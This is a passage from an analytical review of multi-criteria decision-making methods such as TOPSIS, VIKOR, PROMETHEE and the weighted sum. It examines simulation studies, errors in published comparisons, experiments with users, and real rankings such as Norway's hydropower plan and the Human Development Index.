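*A comparative analysis of multi-criteria decision-making methods* (Ceballos, Lamata and Pelta, 2016) compared TOPSIS, MULTIMOORA and VIKOR on 1,600 generated tables with three to nine options, five to twenty criteria and equal weights. MULTIMOORA combines three rankings, by weighted sum, largest shortfall and weighted product. VIKOR was run with v at 0, 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, it ranks options by total shortfall alone, which gives the same ranking as the min-max weighted sum.

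Sałabun and colleagues (2020), in *Are MCDA Methods Benchmarkable?*, used tables with 3 to 100 options and two to five criteria. They compared methods and also ran each one with different normalisations. The table below puts some of their results for TOPSIS beside those of Ceballos and colleagues. The figures are all average rank correlations for five equally weighted criteria.

| Options | TOPSIS and VIKOR (v = 1) | TOPSIS and MULTIMOORA | TOPSIS with min-max and with vector normalisation |
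|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.86 | – |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.88 | – |
| 10 | – | – | 0.92 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.995 |

The first and last columns change in almost the same way, although the last one compares TOPSIS only with itself. Most of the apparent difference between TOPSIS and VIKOR in small tables could therefore come from normalisation. Min-max scaling distorts a table most when there are few options. With three options, the scaled scores on every criterion include a 0 and a 1, however close the original scores were. TOPSIS and MULTIMOORA both use vector normalisation, and their agreement hardly depends on the number of options. Ceballos and colleagues advise against using these two together because their rankings are so similar that the second method adds little.

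Some normalisations produce different rankings even when there are many options. Sałabun and colleagues compared TOPSIS rankings under min-max and sum normalisation and found an average correlation of 0.57 with three options and 0.75 with 100. Sum normalisation typically takes reciprocals of criteria on which lower is better, which changes the relative spacing of the values as well as their range. Two analysts who both report using TOPSIS could therefore disagree more than one using TOPSIS and another using MULTIMOORA.

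The weights also affect agreement. With three options and five criteria, the correlation between min-max and vector TOPSIS rose from 0.70 with equal weights to 0.96 with entropy weights. Entropy weights often put most of the weight on one or two criteria, and methods give more similar results when one criterion largely determines them.

The 2023 comparison of TOPSIS with the weighted sum contains an even clearer case of normalisation at work. Ciardiello and Genovese tried three ways to measure distance in TOPSIS: straight-line distance, taxicab distance and the largest single gap. Taxicab distance gave the rankings closest to the weighted sum, which they attribute to similar formal properties. In fact, the two rules are identical apart from normalisation. If r is a normalised score, and max and min are the highest and lowest in its column, the two taxicab distances for any option add up to

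D⁺ + D⁻ = Σ w(max − r) + Σ w(r − min) = Σ w(max − min)

With taxicab distance, the total D⁺ + D⁻ is the same for every option. Closeness is D⁻ divided by this total, so the ranking depends only on the weighted sum, Σ wr. On the raw scores of the three projects, taxicab TOPSIS ranks A first, with 0.507 against B's 0.452, while straight-line TOPSIS ranks B first.

The two methods still differed in the simulation because Ciardiello and Genovese normalised the scores for TOPSIS but not for the weighted sum. With evenly spread random scores, the divisors in vector normalisation typically vary between columns by about 9% with 25 options and by 4.5% with 100, so the two rankings converge as the number of options increases. Only the results for the other two distances show any effect of the aggregation rule itself, and they also include the effect of normalisation.

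### Two misleading results about VIKOR

Ceballos and colleagues found that VIKOR often produced no ranking at all when v was 0 or 0.5.

| Options | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 15 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 53% | 88% | 98% |
| 7 | 0% | 14% | 44% | 72% |
| 9 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 44% |

The table gives the share of problems that VIKOR could not rank. VIKOR fails when every option has the same largest weighted shortfall, because the formula then divides by zero. With equal weights, this happens whenever each option has the lowest score on at least one criterion. For three options and twenty criteria, the chance is 99.9%.

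The failures come mainly from the equal weights, though Ceballos and colleagues conclude that v = 1 is the only safe setting. If the weights all differ and no scores are tied, only one option can have the lowest score on each criterion, so two options' largest shortfalls will rarely be equal. With equal weights, VIKOR with v = 0 couldn't separate options that were each worst on some criterion. This helps explain why its average correlation with TOPSIS was only 0.33 in the table sizes where it usually worked.

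The other result comes from a worked example by Sałabun and colleagues with five options and three criteria. With equal weights, TOPSIS, PROMETHEE II and COPRAS (which totals the benefits and costs separately) all ranked option 1 first. VIKOR ranked option 5 first and option 1 third.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.631 | 0.581 |
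| 3 | 0.565 | 0.295 | 0.701 |
| 4 | 0.423 | 0.602 | 0.509 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.637 | 0.786 |

The last criterion in the study is a cost, so lower is better. Option 1 is therefore the best on all three criteria and dominates the other four options, so no sound method should rank it third. The published VIKOR rankings exactly match what the formula gives if higher is better on every criterion, for all three sets of weights in the example. VIKOR also ranked option 1 first whenever the scores were normalised beforehand, which reversed the cost criterion so that higher was better.

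The random tables show the same pattern. For 100 options and equal weights, the correlation between VIKOR with and without prior min-max normalisation was −0.03 with two criteria, 0.34 with three, 0.07 with four and 0.26 with five. Reversing half of the criteria should give a correlation near 0, and reversing one in three should give about 0.33. The low correlations therefore look like the result of a mistake about the direction of the cost criteria. The example compares this version of VIKOR with the other three methods, so the study is weak evidence that VIKOR disagrees with them.

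### Larger recent simulations

Simulations from 2025 and 2026 are much larger, but most of them do not test whether the choice of method changes what gets chosen. *Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability* (Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun, 2025) ran 900,000 problems with ten options and four to twelve criteria. It removed the least important criterion, then the next least important, and stopped when the ranking changed. The methods were COPRAS, MARCOS, ARAS (which divides each option's total by that of an ideal option) and MAIRCA (which adds up gaps between ideal and actual scores).

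Removing the least important of four criteria changed the ranking in 76% to 80% of problems, depending on the method. With twelve criteria, it did so in 32% to 37%. The authors suggest that COPRAS and MAIRCA may suit changing or incomplete decision problems better, but the methods differed by at most five percentage points in each case, far less than the difference between four and twelve criteria. The figures include any change in the ranking, even a swap of ninth and tenth place, so they don't measure how often the top choice changed.

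Three of the four methods in the experiment were also the same rule, a weighted sum, with different scaling. MAIRCA ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum with min-max normalisation, and MARCOS in the same order as one with maximum normalisation. ARAS matches a weighted sum with sum normalisation when the ideal option is added to the table.

*Comparison of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods Under Comprehensive Sensitivity Analysis* changed many scores in a table at once and found that the RAM method had the most stable rankings. Stability is useful when scores are uncertain, but it doesn't make a ranking right, because even an alphabetical list of the options would stay the same when the scores changed.

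The test of DEPART compared it with other methods on 45,000 problems. Its average correlation with VIKOR was lower in the larger problems, although they had more options. Those problems also had more criteria, which the other simulations suggest would lower agreement. Shkurina's simulation reports how often the winner changed, but it compares true weights with estimated ones under the same rule.

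### How far random tables resemble real ones

Nearly all these studies draw every score independently, but real criteria are rarely independent. Sometimes an option that scores highly on one criterion tends to score highly on the others, as a well-run project might. One option then dominates another more often than it would if scores were independent, and methods agree more, as they did on the ten-option table used to test DEPART.

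In a shortlist, by contrast, the criteria tend to conflict, because once a funder has rejected the projects that are poor on most criteria, the remaining ones are likely to be strong on different criteria. In the exact case above, leaving out the tables with a dominated option raises the rate of disagreement from 15.8% to 21.1%. A simulation with independent criteria could therefore overstate disagreement for unscreened applications and understate it for a shortlist.

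The choice of normalisation also matters unusually little in random tables. When every column has the same distribution, different normalisations leave the exchange rates between criteria almost unchanged, at least with many options. Real columns can have very different ranges. For the three projects, vector normalisation divides criterion 1 by 138 and criterion 3 by 69, whereas the divisors for random columns with 25 options typically differ by only 9%. Simulations therefore probably understate how often the choice of normalisation changes the winner in practice.

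Most simulations also give every method the same weights. But weights mean different things in different methods, and the simulated decision-maker has no preferences for the weights to represent.

### Choosing a standard and measuring the loss

Buede and Maxwell judged methods against value theory, while Zanakis and colleagues compared them with the weighted sum, which Ciardiello and Genovese say they chose for its simplicity. That makes the weighted sum a convenient baseline, but the option it ranks first isn't necessarily correct. If the funder accepts that strength on one criterion can fully make up for weakness on another, TOPSIS is wrong when it disagrees with a weighted sum that uses the right exchange rates. If the funder would never accept a project as weak on one criterion as A, the weighted sum is wrong instead, and the same rate of disagreement counts against it rather than TOPSIS.

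Scoring the methods doesn't avoid this problem, because judging them on several criteria is itself a multi-criteria decision, and researchers need a method to make it. *An examination of the effectiveness of multi-dimensional decision-making methods* (1989) used two criteria to look for the best of four methods: the weighted sum, the weighted product, AHP and a revised form of AHP. Its subtitle describes the result as "a decision-making paradox".

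A researcher can instead give each simulated decision-maker known preferences and check which method finds the option that person would like best. This is a better design, but the result depends on the preferences the researcher chooses. For example, additive methods will do well if everyone has an additive value function, as will methods with vetoes if many people have minimum standards.

When preferences are known, a researcher can also measure how much worse a wrong choice is than the best one. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* does this for weighting methods. Its simulation adds random error to a person's judgements and tests how good the resulting decisions are with equal weights, weights from a ranking of the criteria, and weights from ratio judgements. It doesn't compare aggregation rules.

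Studies of whole methods have mostly reported correlations or counted matches. Buede and Maxwell considered both how often methods differed and how significant the differences were, and found that the situations with the biggest differences depended on the method. Ciardiello and Genovese recorded how many places each method's winner fell in the other method's ranking. This is more informative than a yes-or-no match, but it doesn't measure how much value is lost. Falling one place among three options may lose much more value than falling five places among 100 nearly tied ones.

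Neither figure can be worked out from a correlation. In 100 tables with three options and ten criteria, Ceballos and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.51 between TOPSIS and VIKOR with v = 1. If there were no ties, the winner could have changed in 98 of the tables or in none. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three options gives a coefficient of 0.5 whether the swap is at the top or the bottom, so 98 tables with one swap and two with identical rankings average 0.51 either way.

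How large a loss looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the raw weighted sum represents the funder's preferences correctly, and another method leads the funder to choose B, which scores 65, instead of A, which scores 67, a loss of 3% of A's value. Picking one of the three projects at random would score 63.8 on average, so choosing A gains only 3.2 points over chance, and choosing B gives up 63% of that gain.

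## Method comparisons on real decisions and with human users

Because simulated scores and weights don't come from real projects or people, researchers have also compared methods on decisions that organisations faced. Some applied several methods to published performance tables, while others asked planners or students to make a choice and looked at how much the method affected it.

### Six water-planning decisions

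Hajkowicz and Higgins ran five methods on each of six published tables from water planning, with subjects ranging from a city's pipes and treatment plants to irrigation policy. The methods were the weighted sum, PROMETHEE II, compromise programming, range of value and Evamix. All five used min-max scores. Four used the published weights, and range of value used only the order of those weights. "Cardinal" scores in the table below are measurements whose differences are meaningful.

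| Country | Options | Criteria | Scores | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | 9 | ordinal and cardinal | 0.81 |
| Austria | 12 | 32 | ordinal and cardinal | 0.91 |
| Lebanon | 5 | 11 | ordinal and cardinal | 1.00 |
| India | 6 | 3 | cardinal | 1.00 |
| Brazil | 12 | 6 | cardinal | 0.98 |
| Thailand | 10 | 7 | cardinal | 1.00 |

All five methods ranked the same option first in every table. The lowest correlation between any two methods was 0.29, between range of value and Evamix in the Iranian table. Hajkowicz and Higgins conclude that using a different method is unlikely to change a ranking much, provided the method handles ordinal scores properly.

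Much of this agreement follows from the methods' formulas. The version of PROMETHEE II that Hajkowicz and Higgins used always ranks options in the same order as the weighted sum, and so does compromise programming with an exponent of 1. They don't state which exponent they used, but all the correlations they list between compromise programming and the weighted sum are 1.00, as an exponent of 1 would guarantee.

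Evamix counts only which option is better on ordinal criteria, but uses the size of the lead on cardinal ones. If all the criteria are cardinal and the exponent is again 1, it averages each option's weighted leads and deficits against the others, as PROMETHEE II does here, so it also ranks options as the weighted sum does. In the Indian, Brazilian and Thai tables, four of the five methods could therefore be the same rule.

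Range of value is the only method in the set that always works differently. The analyst finds the highest and lowest weighted sums an option could get under any weights that keep the criteria in the same order of importance, then ranks the options by the midpoint. If our funder ranked the three criteria in the order 1, 2, 3, Project A's raw total could be anywhere from 63.3 to 100, with a midpoint of 81.7, while B's would always be 65. A's lead grows from 2 points to almost 17 because the method uses the order of the funder's weights but not how close they are.

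Counting the three identical methods once lowers the average correlation between methods from 0.76 to 0.57 in the Iranian table and from 0.89 to 0.82 in the Austrian one. The agreement on first place is more impressive than these correlations, since even the least similar pair of methods shared it. But Evamix and the weighted sum ranked different options second and third in the Iranian table, which could matter to a city with money for more than one project.

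Hajkowicz and Higgins attribute the strong disagreements to tables that mix ordinal and cardinal scores. This fits the Iranian table, where Evamix, which treats ordinal scores separately, had a correlation of only 0.52 with the weighted sum. In the Austrian table, however, that correlation was 0.97. The lower correlations there all involved range of value, which ignores the size of the weights and had a correlation of 0.75 with the weighted sum. Range of value was also the only method that departed from the others in the Brazilian table, which had no ordinal scores. In the Austrian and Brazilian tables, then, ignoring the size of the weights changed the ranking more than treating ordinal scores separately did.

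They also argue that analysts should spend more effort on choosing options, criteria and weights than on choosing a method. That is sensible advice, but the study can't show that these choices matter more, because it held them fixed. It also held the normalisation fixed, which removed one of the main reasons analysts using different methods get different results.

### Twelve heating companies

*A Comparison of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods for Sustainability Assessment* (Daugavietis, Soloha and colleagues, 2022) found more disagreement. The study ranked twelve Latvian district heating companies on eight criteria, including carbon emissions, price and heat losses. The weights came from a survey of stakeholders using AHP's pairwise comparisons. They ranged from 6% for the share of heat from cogeneration (producing heat and electricity together) to 17% for the heat price.

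Three of the five methods put company 10 first, while ELECTRE put company 9 first and data envelopment analysis (DEA) put company 12 first. The five methods produced four different rankings because the weighted sum and PROMETHEE gave identical ones. Daugavietis and colleagues attribute that match to the preference function they chose.

DEA differs from the other methods in its weights as well as its aggregation rule. Instead of using the stakeholders' weights, it calculates separate weights for each company, choosing those that give the company its highest possible score. Company 12 has the highest heat losses of the twelve, and the stakeholders gave heat losses 17% of the weight. DEA can give that criterion almost no weight when it assesses company 12, so its result doesn't contradict a ranking based on the stakeholders' stated preferences.

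The remaining disagreement is over companies 9 and 10, which are almost tied, with weighted sums of 0.64 and 0.65. All five methods put the same six companies in the top half, so a programme that supported six companies would support the same ones whichever method it used.

The rank correlations don't reflect these differences. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.965 with both TOPSIS and ELECTRE, but of the two, only TOPSIS picks the same winner. Its correlation with DEA is 0.85, although DEA ranks company 10 fourth.

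Daugavietis and colleagues also repeated the analysis with equal weights. They report that the top six stayed in the same order under the weighted sum, ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, but this misreads their own results. Their table gives the positions of companies 1 to 12 in turn, and they treat it as a list of companies from best to worst. The correct reading is very different:

| Method | Winner with stakeholders' weights | Winner with equal weights |
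|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | company 10 | company 8 |
| TOPSIS | company 10 | company 8 |
| PROMETHEE | company 10 | company 8 |
| ELECTRE | company 9 | company 8 |

Recalculating the weighted sum from the published scores confirms this. With equal weights, company 8 gets 0.667, company 12 gets 0.660 and company 10 gets 0.632. Company 8 gains because it produces 97% of its heat by cogeneration, and the weight on cogeneration rises from 6% to 12.5%.

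Changing the weights therefore changed the winner under all four methods. The choice of method mattered only with the stakeholders' weights, when ELECTRE gave a different result from the other three. The results also undermine the advice from Daugavietis and colleagues that analysts using the weighted sum, ELECTRE or PROMETHEE can start with equal weights.

### Thirty banks ranked upside down

*A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods* (Nguyen, Pham and Vu, 2025) ranked 30 Vietnamese banks with four methods, MOORA, RAM, FUCA and CURLI, and compared the results with an earlier ranking under CAMELS, a rating system that uses six indicators such as capital, earnings and liquidity. FUCA and CURLI had correlations above 0.99 with the CAMELS ranking, while MOORA and RAM both had −1.0265. A correlation cannot be below −1, so the paper's largest disagreement reflects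 a calculation or reporting error rather than a difference between the methods.

A correlation can't be lower than −1. Nguyen and colleagues got this figure by applying the formula for rankings without ties to a ranking in which several banks tie. The negative sign comes from a more serious mistake. Their data gave each bank's rank on each indicator, with 1 for the best bank and 30 for the worst, but they ran MOORA and RAM as if higher numbers were better. Both methods therefore put the last bank under CAMELS first and the first bank last.

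Normalisation can't have reversed the ranking, although Nguyen and colleagues blame it, saying it destroyed the original character of the data. Every column contains ranks from 1 to about 30, so normalisation divides all the columns by nearly the same number. MOORA's scores are FUCA's scores multiplied by about 0.0017. With the direction corrected, the two methods would give almost the same ranking.

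The high correlations aren't evidence of quality either. FUCA orders the banks by their average rank on the six indicators, which is exactly how the CAMELS benchmark orders them. Its correlation with the benchmark is below 1 only because it broke some ties. CURLI counts how often each bank beats the others on an indicator, which is nearly the same calculation. The study is a good reason to check the direction of every criterion, but it doesn't show whether these four methods would disagree when used correctly.

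### What reviews of applications found

*Multi-criteria decision analysis in environmental sciences* (Huang, Keisler and Linkov, 2011) reviewed ten years of environmental applications. It found "a few papers" that used several methods on the same problem. In these, the recommended course of action did not vary significantly with the method, but they are too few to show how often methods agree.

*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Tools to Two Contaminated Sediment Case Studies* (2007) used three methods for decisions about contaminated sediment in New York/New Jersey Harbor and at the Cocheco River in New Hampshire. All three gave similar solutions at both sites.

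Nguyen and colleagues summarise eight studies in which the methods performed alike and nine in which they did not. In a comparison of energy options for Serbia, for example, TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE gave similar results, as did MULTIMOORA and COPRAS, but the two groups differed. Nguyen and colleagues selected these studies as examples, so the near-even split is not an estimate of how often methods disagree. Some of the agreement also arises because methods are effectively the same rule. In one study, five methods ranked milling options alike, but two of them, MABAC and MAIRCA, always rank options in the same order as the min-max weighted sum.

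Hyde's *Uncertainty Analysis Methods For Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2006) offers a better explanation for the mixed results. Hyde surveys a dozen comparisons and notes that many that found little difference between methods had options that were far apart. Larichev and colleagues, for instance, got similar results from several methods in 1993 when the options were clearly different. Olson and colleagues found in 1995 that the choice of method can change the ranking of options that are nearly equal in value, even for careful and consistent decision-makers.

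This fits the Latvian case, where the methods that used the same weights gave different results for two companies that were almost tied. The choice between nearly tied options can still matter, because options with similar totals can differ greatly in content, as Projects A and B do.

### When people use several methods themselves

Decision-makers must answer different questions about weights, thresholds or targets for each method, and their answers may be inconsistent with one another. Rerunning a published table leaves out this step. Experiments with users can measure its effect as well as that of the aggregation rule.

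Hobbs, Chankong and colleagues (1992), in *Does choice of multicriteria method matter?*, asked US Army Corps of Engineers staff to screen urban water supply plans using additive value functions, multiplicative utility functions, ELECTRE I and goal programming, which finds the option closest to a set of targets. The staff also tried three ways to set weights: direct rating, trade-offs and AHP.

Hobbs and colleagues found that the method could affect decisions at least as much as the person using it. An agency that chooses its decision-makers carefully should therefore also consider which method it gives them. This is much stronger evidence that methods matter than the six water-planning tables, because the participants were professionals making judgements in their own field.

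The experiment varied how people set the weights as well as the aggregation rule, so the large effect can't be attributed to aggregation rules alone. Hobbs and colleagues found strong evidence that direct rating, the most common way to set weights, tends to produce weights that don't represent the trade-offs people are willing to make. Part of the method's effect could therefore come from bad weights, and asking people better questions when setting the weights could reduce it.

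The planners generally preferred simple, transparent methods, and additive value functions were the favourite. But no method had majority support, and many participants would rather have used no formal method.

Another water planning experiment, published the same year by Goicoechea and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Hyde, it found no significant differences between ELECTRE, AHP and value functions. Hyde counts it among the studies whose options were distinctly different, which may explain the result. If one plan is much better than the rest, most methods will select it. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that the methods have the same effect, especially in an experiment with few participants.

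Hobbs and Meier (1994), in *Multicriteria methods for resource planning*, worked with Seattle City Light, the city's electricity utility. Planners and interest group representatives chose a portfolio of energy resources using direct weights, trade-off weights, additive value functions and goal programming. Most participants thought such methods could improve their insight and confidence. The experiment also confirmed biases in the methods that psychologists had already identified, and no method came out best. Hobbs and Meier recommend using at least two methods to check consistency.

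Hyde also describes a 2001 experiment by Bell and colleagues that compared nine methods, including several kinds of value function, goal programming, ELECTRE I and a rule that minimises the largest regret. The correlations between methods were low, and no method predicted people's choices well. Both the method and the person strongly affected the results. Every method was preferred by someone, but none was popular with everyone.

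These experiments are hard to interpret because a person who uses two methods may give different answers due to tiredness, learning or a change of mind, as well as the methods themselves. Hyde mentions that the order of the methods and peculiarities of the software can also affect results. A researcher can estimate this background noise by having some people use the same method twice. If repeating a method changes the winner for 20% of people and switching methods changes it for 30%, the switch itself accounts for much less than the full 30%.

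### Predicting people's own rankings

Another test of a method is whether it reproduces a choice people have already made without help. Leoneti asked 20 Brazilian students to rank five travel destinations using a table of eight criteria, including cost, safety and cultural attractions. The students also ranked the criteria, and Leoneti converted these rankings into weights with the rank order centroid formula. Leoneti then used the same weights in five methods, without asking the students new questions for each one.

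| Method | Same first choice as the student | Same complete ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TOPSIS | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| PROMETHEE II | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Weighted sum | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| ELECTRE III | 11 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| TODIM | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

TODIM is a Brazilian method based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Leoneti reports slightly higher percentages for the first choices, apparently from dividing by 19 instead of 20.

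Predicting the favourite for 15 of 20 students is quite good when there are five destinations, since random guessing would get about four right. The difference between 15 and 14 is too small to show that TOPSIS is better than the weighted sum. Getting all five positions right is much harder, and not every failure can be blamed on the methods, because the centroid formula gave each student's top criterion 34% of the weight and the bottom one 1.6%, even if the student thought all eight were about equally important.

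The study's correlations are unreliable because Leoneti calculated them incorrectly. Leoneti turned the destinations' letters, A to E, into numbers and compared the letters in each position of two rankings, instead of comparing each destination's positions. One student ranked the destinations D, B, E, C, A, and the weighted sum ranked them D, E, B, A, C. These rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours and have a coefficient of 0.8, but the study reports −0.3. Correcting the mistake for all 20 students raises the weighted sum's average correlation with their own rankings from 0.36 to 0.48.

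The same mistake affects the figures for agreement between methods. Leoneti uses these figures to conclude that the methods gave significantly different rankings for 55% of students, so that conclusion should be disregarded.

It is also unclear what the test measures. People who can already rank options well without help don't need a method, and those who can't would gain nothing from one that always reproduced their ranking. If the method's ranking differs from the student's, the method might misrepresent the student's preferences, or the student might have overlooked something in a table of 40 scores.

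Leoneti asked the students whether they regretted their original ranking after seeing the results. The median answer was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The students trusted their own judgement, although people often defend a choice they have just made. One student said the methods might have changed their mind if there had been more time to evaluate the options.

### The method compared with the person

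In Leoneti's data, switching from one student to another changes the winner more often than switching between the weighted sum and TOPSIS. When the rankings are recalculated from the published scores and weights, the two methods give different winners for 3 of the 20 students (15%). Under the weighted sum alone, the winner differs between students in 116 of the 190 possible pairs (61%).

The effect is larger for less similar methods. The weighted sum matched the first choices of 14 students and TODIM matched those of 7, so the two must have picked different winners for at least 7 students, or 35%. Even this minimum is substantial, though it is well below the effect of changing the student.

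Differences in the participants and the decisions may explain why Hobbs and colleagues, in contrast, found that the method could matter as much as the person. Leoneti's students were choosing a holiday, where tastes vary widely, while the Army engineers who screened water plans shared a profession and an employer. People with similar values will give similar answers, which reduces the effect of the person and makes the effect of the method look larger in comparison.

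The engineers also used different procedures to set their weights, whereas each student used the same weights with every method. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment, changing the weighting procedure alone changed the best job for 31% of people.

The results from users and from recalculated tables are therefore compatible. Changing the aggregation rule often leaves the winner unchanged if analysts hold the scores, scales and weights fixed, but the winner changes more often when users also answer a different set of questions for each method. An organisation that chooses a method usually adopts its questions along with its rule, so the experiments with users are the better guide to how the choice of method will affect which option wins.

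### Norway's hydropower projects

Public rankings can determine what a country builds. In the 1980s, Norway ranked 542 possible hydropower projects in a Master Plan for Water Resources. Wenstøp and Carlsen (1988), in *Ranking Hydroelectric Power Projects with Multicriteria Decision Analysis*, reviewed the official list with a formal multi-criteria analysis and found, to their embarrassment, that the two lists were "almost diametrically opposed to each other".

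The two procedures differed in much more than a formula, so the choice of method alone may not explain the extreme difference in results. OECD's *The Norwegian Master Plan for Water Resources* (2002) describes how the official ranking was made. Experts scored each project from −4 to +4 for its effect on 13 interests, such as nature conservation, fish, reindeer husbandry and flood prevention. Officials then sorted the projects in two ways, giving every interest equal weight. One way counted the very bad scores of −3 and −4, which works somewhat like a veto. The other used the average score.

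Officials used both sortings only as a reference. They judged each project individually and put it in one of eight impact classes. They also considered comments from power companies, local authorities and other groups. At this stage, two analysts with the same 13 scores could easily have put a project in different classes.

The next step was more mechanical. A matrix combined the eight impact classes with six classes for the cost of the electricity, and assigned each project to a priority group from 1 (develop first) to 16. Every number in the matrix is the sum of two parts:

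| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Points for impact | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

For example, a project in cost class 3 and impact class 5 gets 1 + 5 = 6. The matrix is therefore an additive value function, with impact points that rise faster as the damage gets worse. The official procedure was less analytical than the one Wenstøp and Carlsen used, but its matrix was a standard multi-criteria method.

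Officials could then move a project by one or two groups, up if it would help a poor region or down if there was strong local resistance. They also promoted some large projects, because several small ones might together do as much damage. Only projects in groups 1 to 5 could apply for a licence, so a project moved from group 7 to group 5 became eligible without any change in its costs or environmental effects.

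The formula alone is unlikely to explain why the lists were nearly opposite, because so many judgements came between the scores and the final list. In simulations that give methods the same scores and weights, the correlations between their rankings are usually well above zero. A near-reversal suggests that the two procedures also involved different value judgements, for instance about how much environmental damage to accept for cheaper power.

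Later researchers tried to work out the trade-off implied by the official ranking. According to the OECD study, the implicit environmental cost averaged about 70% of the financial cost for projects open to licensing, and about 160% for all projects. Such figures help in a dispute like this one because people can debate whether the implied cost is right without first agreeing on a method.

The government backed the official list, and parliament endorsed it. Wenstøp and Carlsen describe a public confrontation between political pragmatism and scientific ideals, followed by cooperation that combined the two. The OECD study credits the official process with producing political consensus, which a better formula alone might not have achieved. But acceptance of the ranking doesn't show that it put the best projects first.

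### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index is a cleaner example of a change in formula. The United Nations Development Programme uses it to rank countries on health, education and income. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores on these three dimensions, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Since then it has been the geometric mean, which is a weighted product with equal weights.

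The change means that a high score on one dimension compensates less for a low score on another. Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and another scores 0.75 on all three. The first country leads by 0.767 to 0.750 on the arithmetic mean but trails by 0.740 to 0.750 on the geometric mean.

When a country's scores are not too far apart, the geometric mean is approximately

G ≈ M − s²/(2M)

where M is the arithmetic mean and s² is the variance of the three scores. The second term is a penalty for uneven development. It is about 0.023 for the first country and zero for the second, which is enough to reverse a lead of 0.017. Two countries change places only if the difference between their penalties is larger than the gap between their arithmetic means. Countries that are equally uneven, or far apart in overall development, keep their order.

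The published rankings from before and after 2010 can't show how many countries moved for this reason, because the UN also replaced some indicators that year, including those for education and income. To isolate the effect of the formula, a researcher would have to calculate both means from the same year's indicators and compare the resulting rankings.

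## Choosing a method and handling disagreement between methods

As the Human Development Index shows, choosing a formula also means deciding how much a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another. An organisation can settle such questions before looking for a formula. Answering four questions rules out many unsuitable methods.

| Question | One possible answer | Another possible answer |
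|---|---|---|
| What result does the decision-maker want? | a ranking: weighted sum, PROMETHEE II | classes fixed in advance: ELECTRE TRI |
| What do the scores mean? | gaps are meaningful: weighted sum, TOPSIS | only the order is meaningful: decision rules |
| Can a strength make up for a weakness? | fully: weighted sum | hardly at all: ELECTRE with a veto |
| What can people say about their preferences? | exchange rates between criteria: value function | which past decisions were right: decision rules |

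*Tentative guidelines to help choosing an appropriate MCDA method* (Guitouni and Martel, 1998) gives seven guidelines. It advises the analyst to identify the stakeholders, ask for preferences in a way that suits how the decision-maker thinks, and settle what kind of result the decision-maker needs. The method should be able to handle the available information, allow an acceptable degree of compensation and make assumptions that hold for the problem. The last guideline concerns the software that comes with the method. These checks are sensible, but the analyst still has to work out which methods pass them.

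Wątróbski and colleagues made that step mechanical by turning their nine characteristics into 31 rules. In one example, a planner wants a complete ranking of three sites for an urban distribution centre on 11 criteria, with weights and scores that are numerical but uncertain. The matching rule gives three methods: fuzzy versions of the weighted sum, TOPSIS and VIKOR.

A user who can answer every question gets 1.8 methods on average, and one who can answer only the four most general questions gets 4.3. These averages count each rule once, however many real decisions fall under it. The funder in the running example has numerical weights and scores, states no uncertainty and wants a complete ranking. That is a very ordinary problem, but its rule returns eight methods, the most of any rule. They include the weighted sum, VIKOR and TOPSIS, which don't all rank the same project first.

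None of the nine characteristics describes compensation, which Wątróbski and colleagues consider essential for sustainability problems but unnecessary for some others. Compensation is also hard to code consistently. Their table lists the weighted sum as fully compensatory and multi-attribute value theory as only partly compensatory, although they describe the weighted sum as the simplest case of that theory.

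### From 205 methods to three

Cinelli and colleagues' software, MCDA-MSS, includes a question about compensation, with the answers none, partial and full. Its 156 characteristics cover the problem, how a method compares options, how people express their preferences, and how uncertainty in the result is treated. The team entered a 0 or a 1 for every characteristic of each of 205 methods, 31,980 entries in all, and accepts that other researchers may disagree with some of them.

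One of their test cases is a 2018 study by El Mazouri and colleagues, who used ELECTRE III to decide which villages should get electricity first. In the software, the user first chooses between ranking, sorting, clustering and choice. The planners wanted to give each village a priority level, which is a sorting problem, but ELECTRE III is a ranking method. The user then enters whether the list of options is final, which it isn't here, because more villages will join as money becomes available. The user must also enter whether the criteria are complete. El Mazouri and colleagues said that more than 20 criteria were relevant but used three.

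No method in the database meets all the requirements, so the user marks those that a method must satisfy, and the software lists the closest matches. These include ELECTRE SORT, OSMPOC and THESEUS, which meet every requirement except handling an incomplete set of criteria. Cinelli and colleagues advise the analyst to discuss any unmet requirement before applying such a method. Adding some of the missing criteria would probably improve the decision more than any choice among these three methods.

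A user who can't answer every question may instead get too many matches. The software then shows which unanswered question would shorten the list most, so the analyst can ask the decision-maker that question first.

Methods that fully match the user's requirements can still rank different options first. In a simplified example from the same article, the user wants scores and a ranking, has exact data and can state exchange rates between criteria. Both the weighted sum with min-max normalisation and multi-attribute value theory fit these requirements. For the three projects, the weighted sum ranks A first, while multi-attribute value theory ranks B first if the value curves flatten out as the square-root curves did.

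### Were the choices in energy studies wrong?

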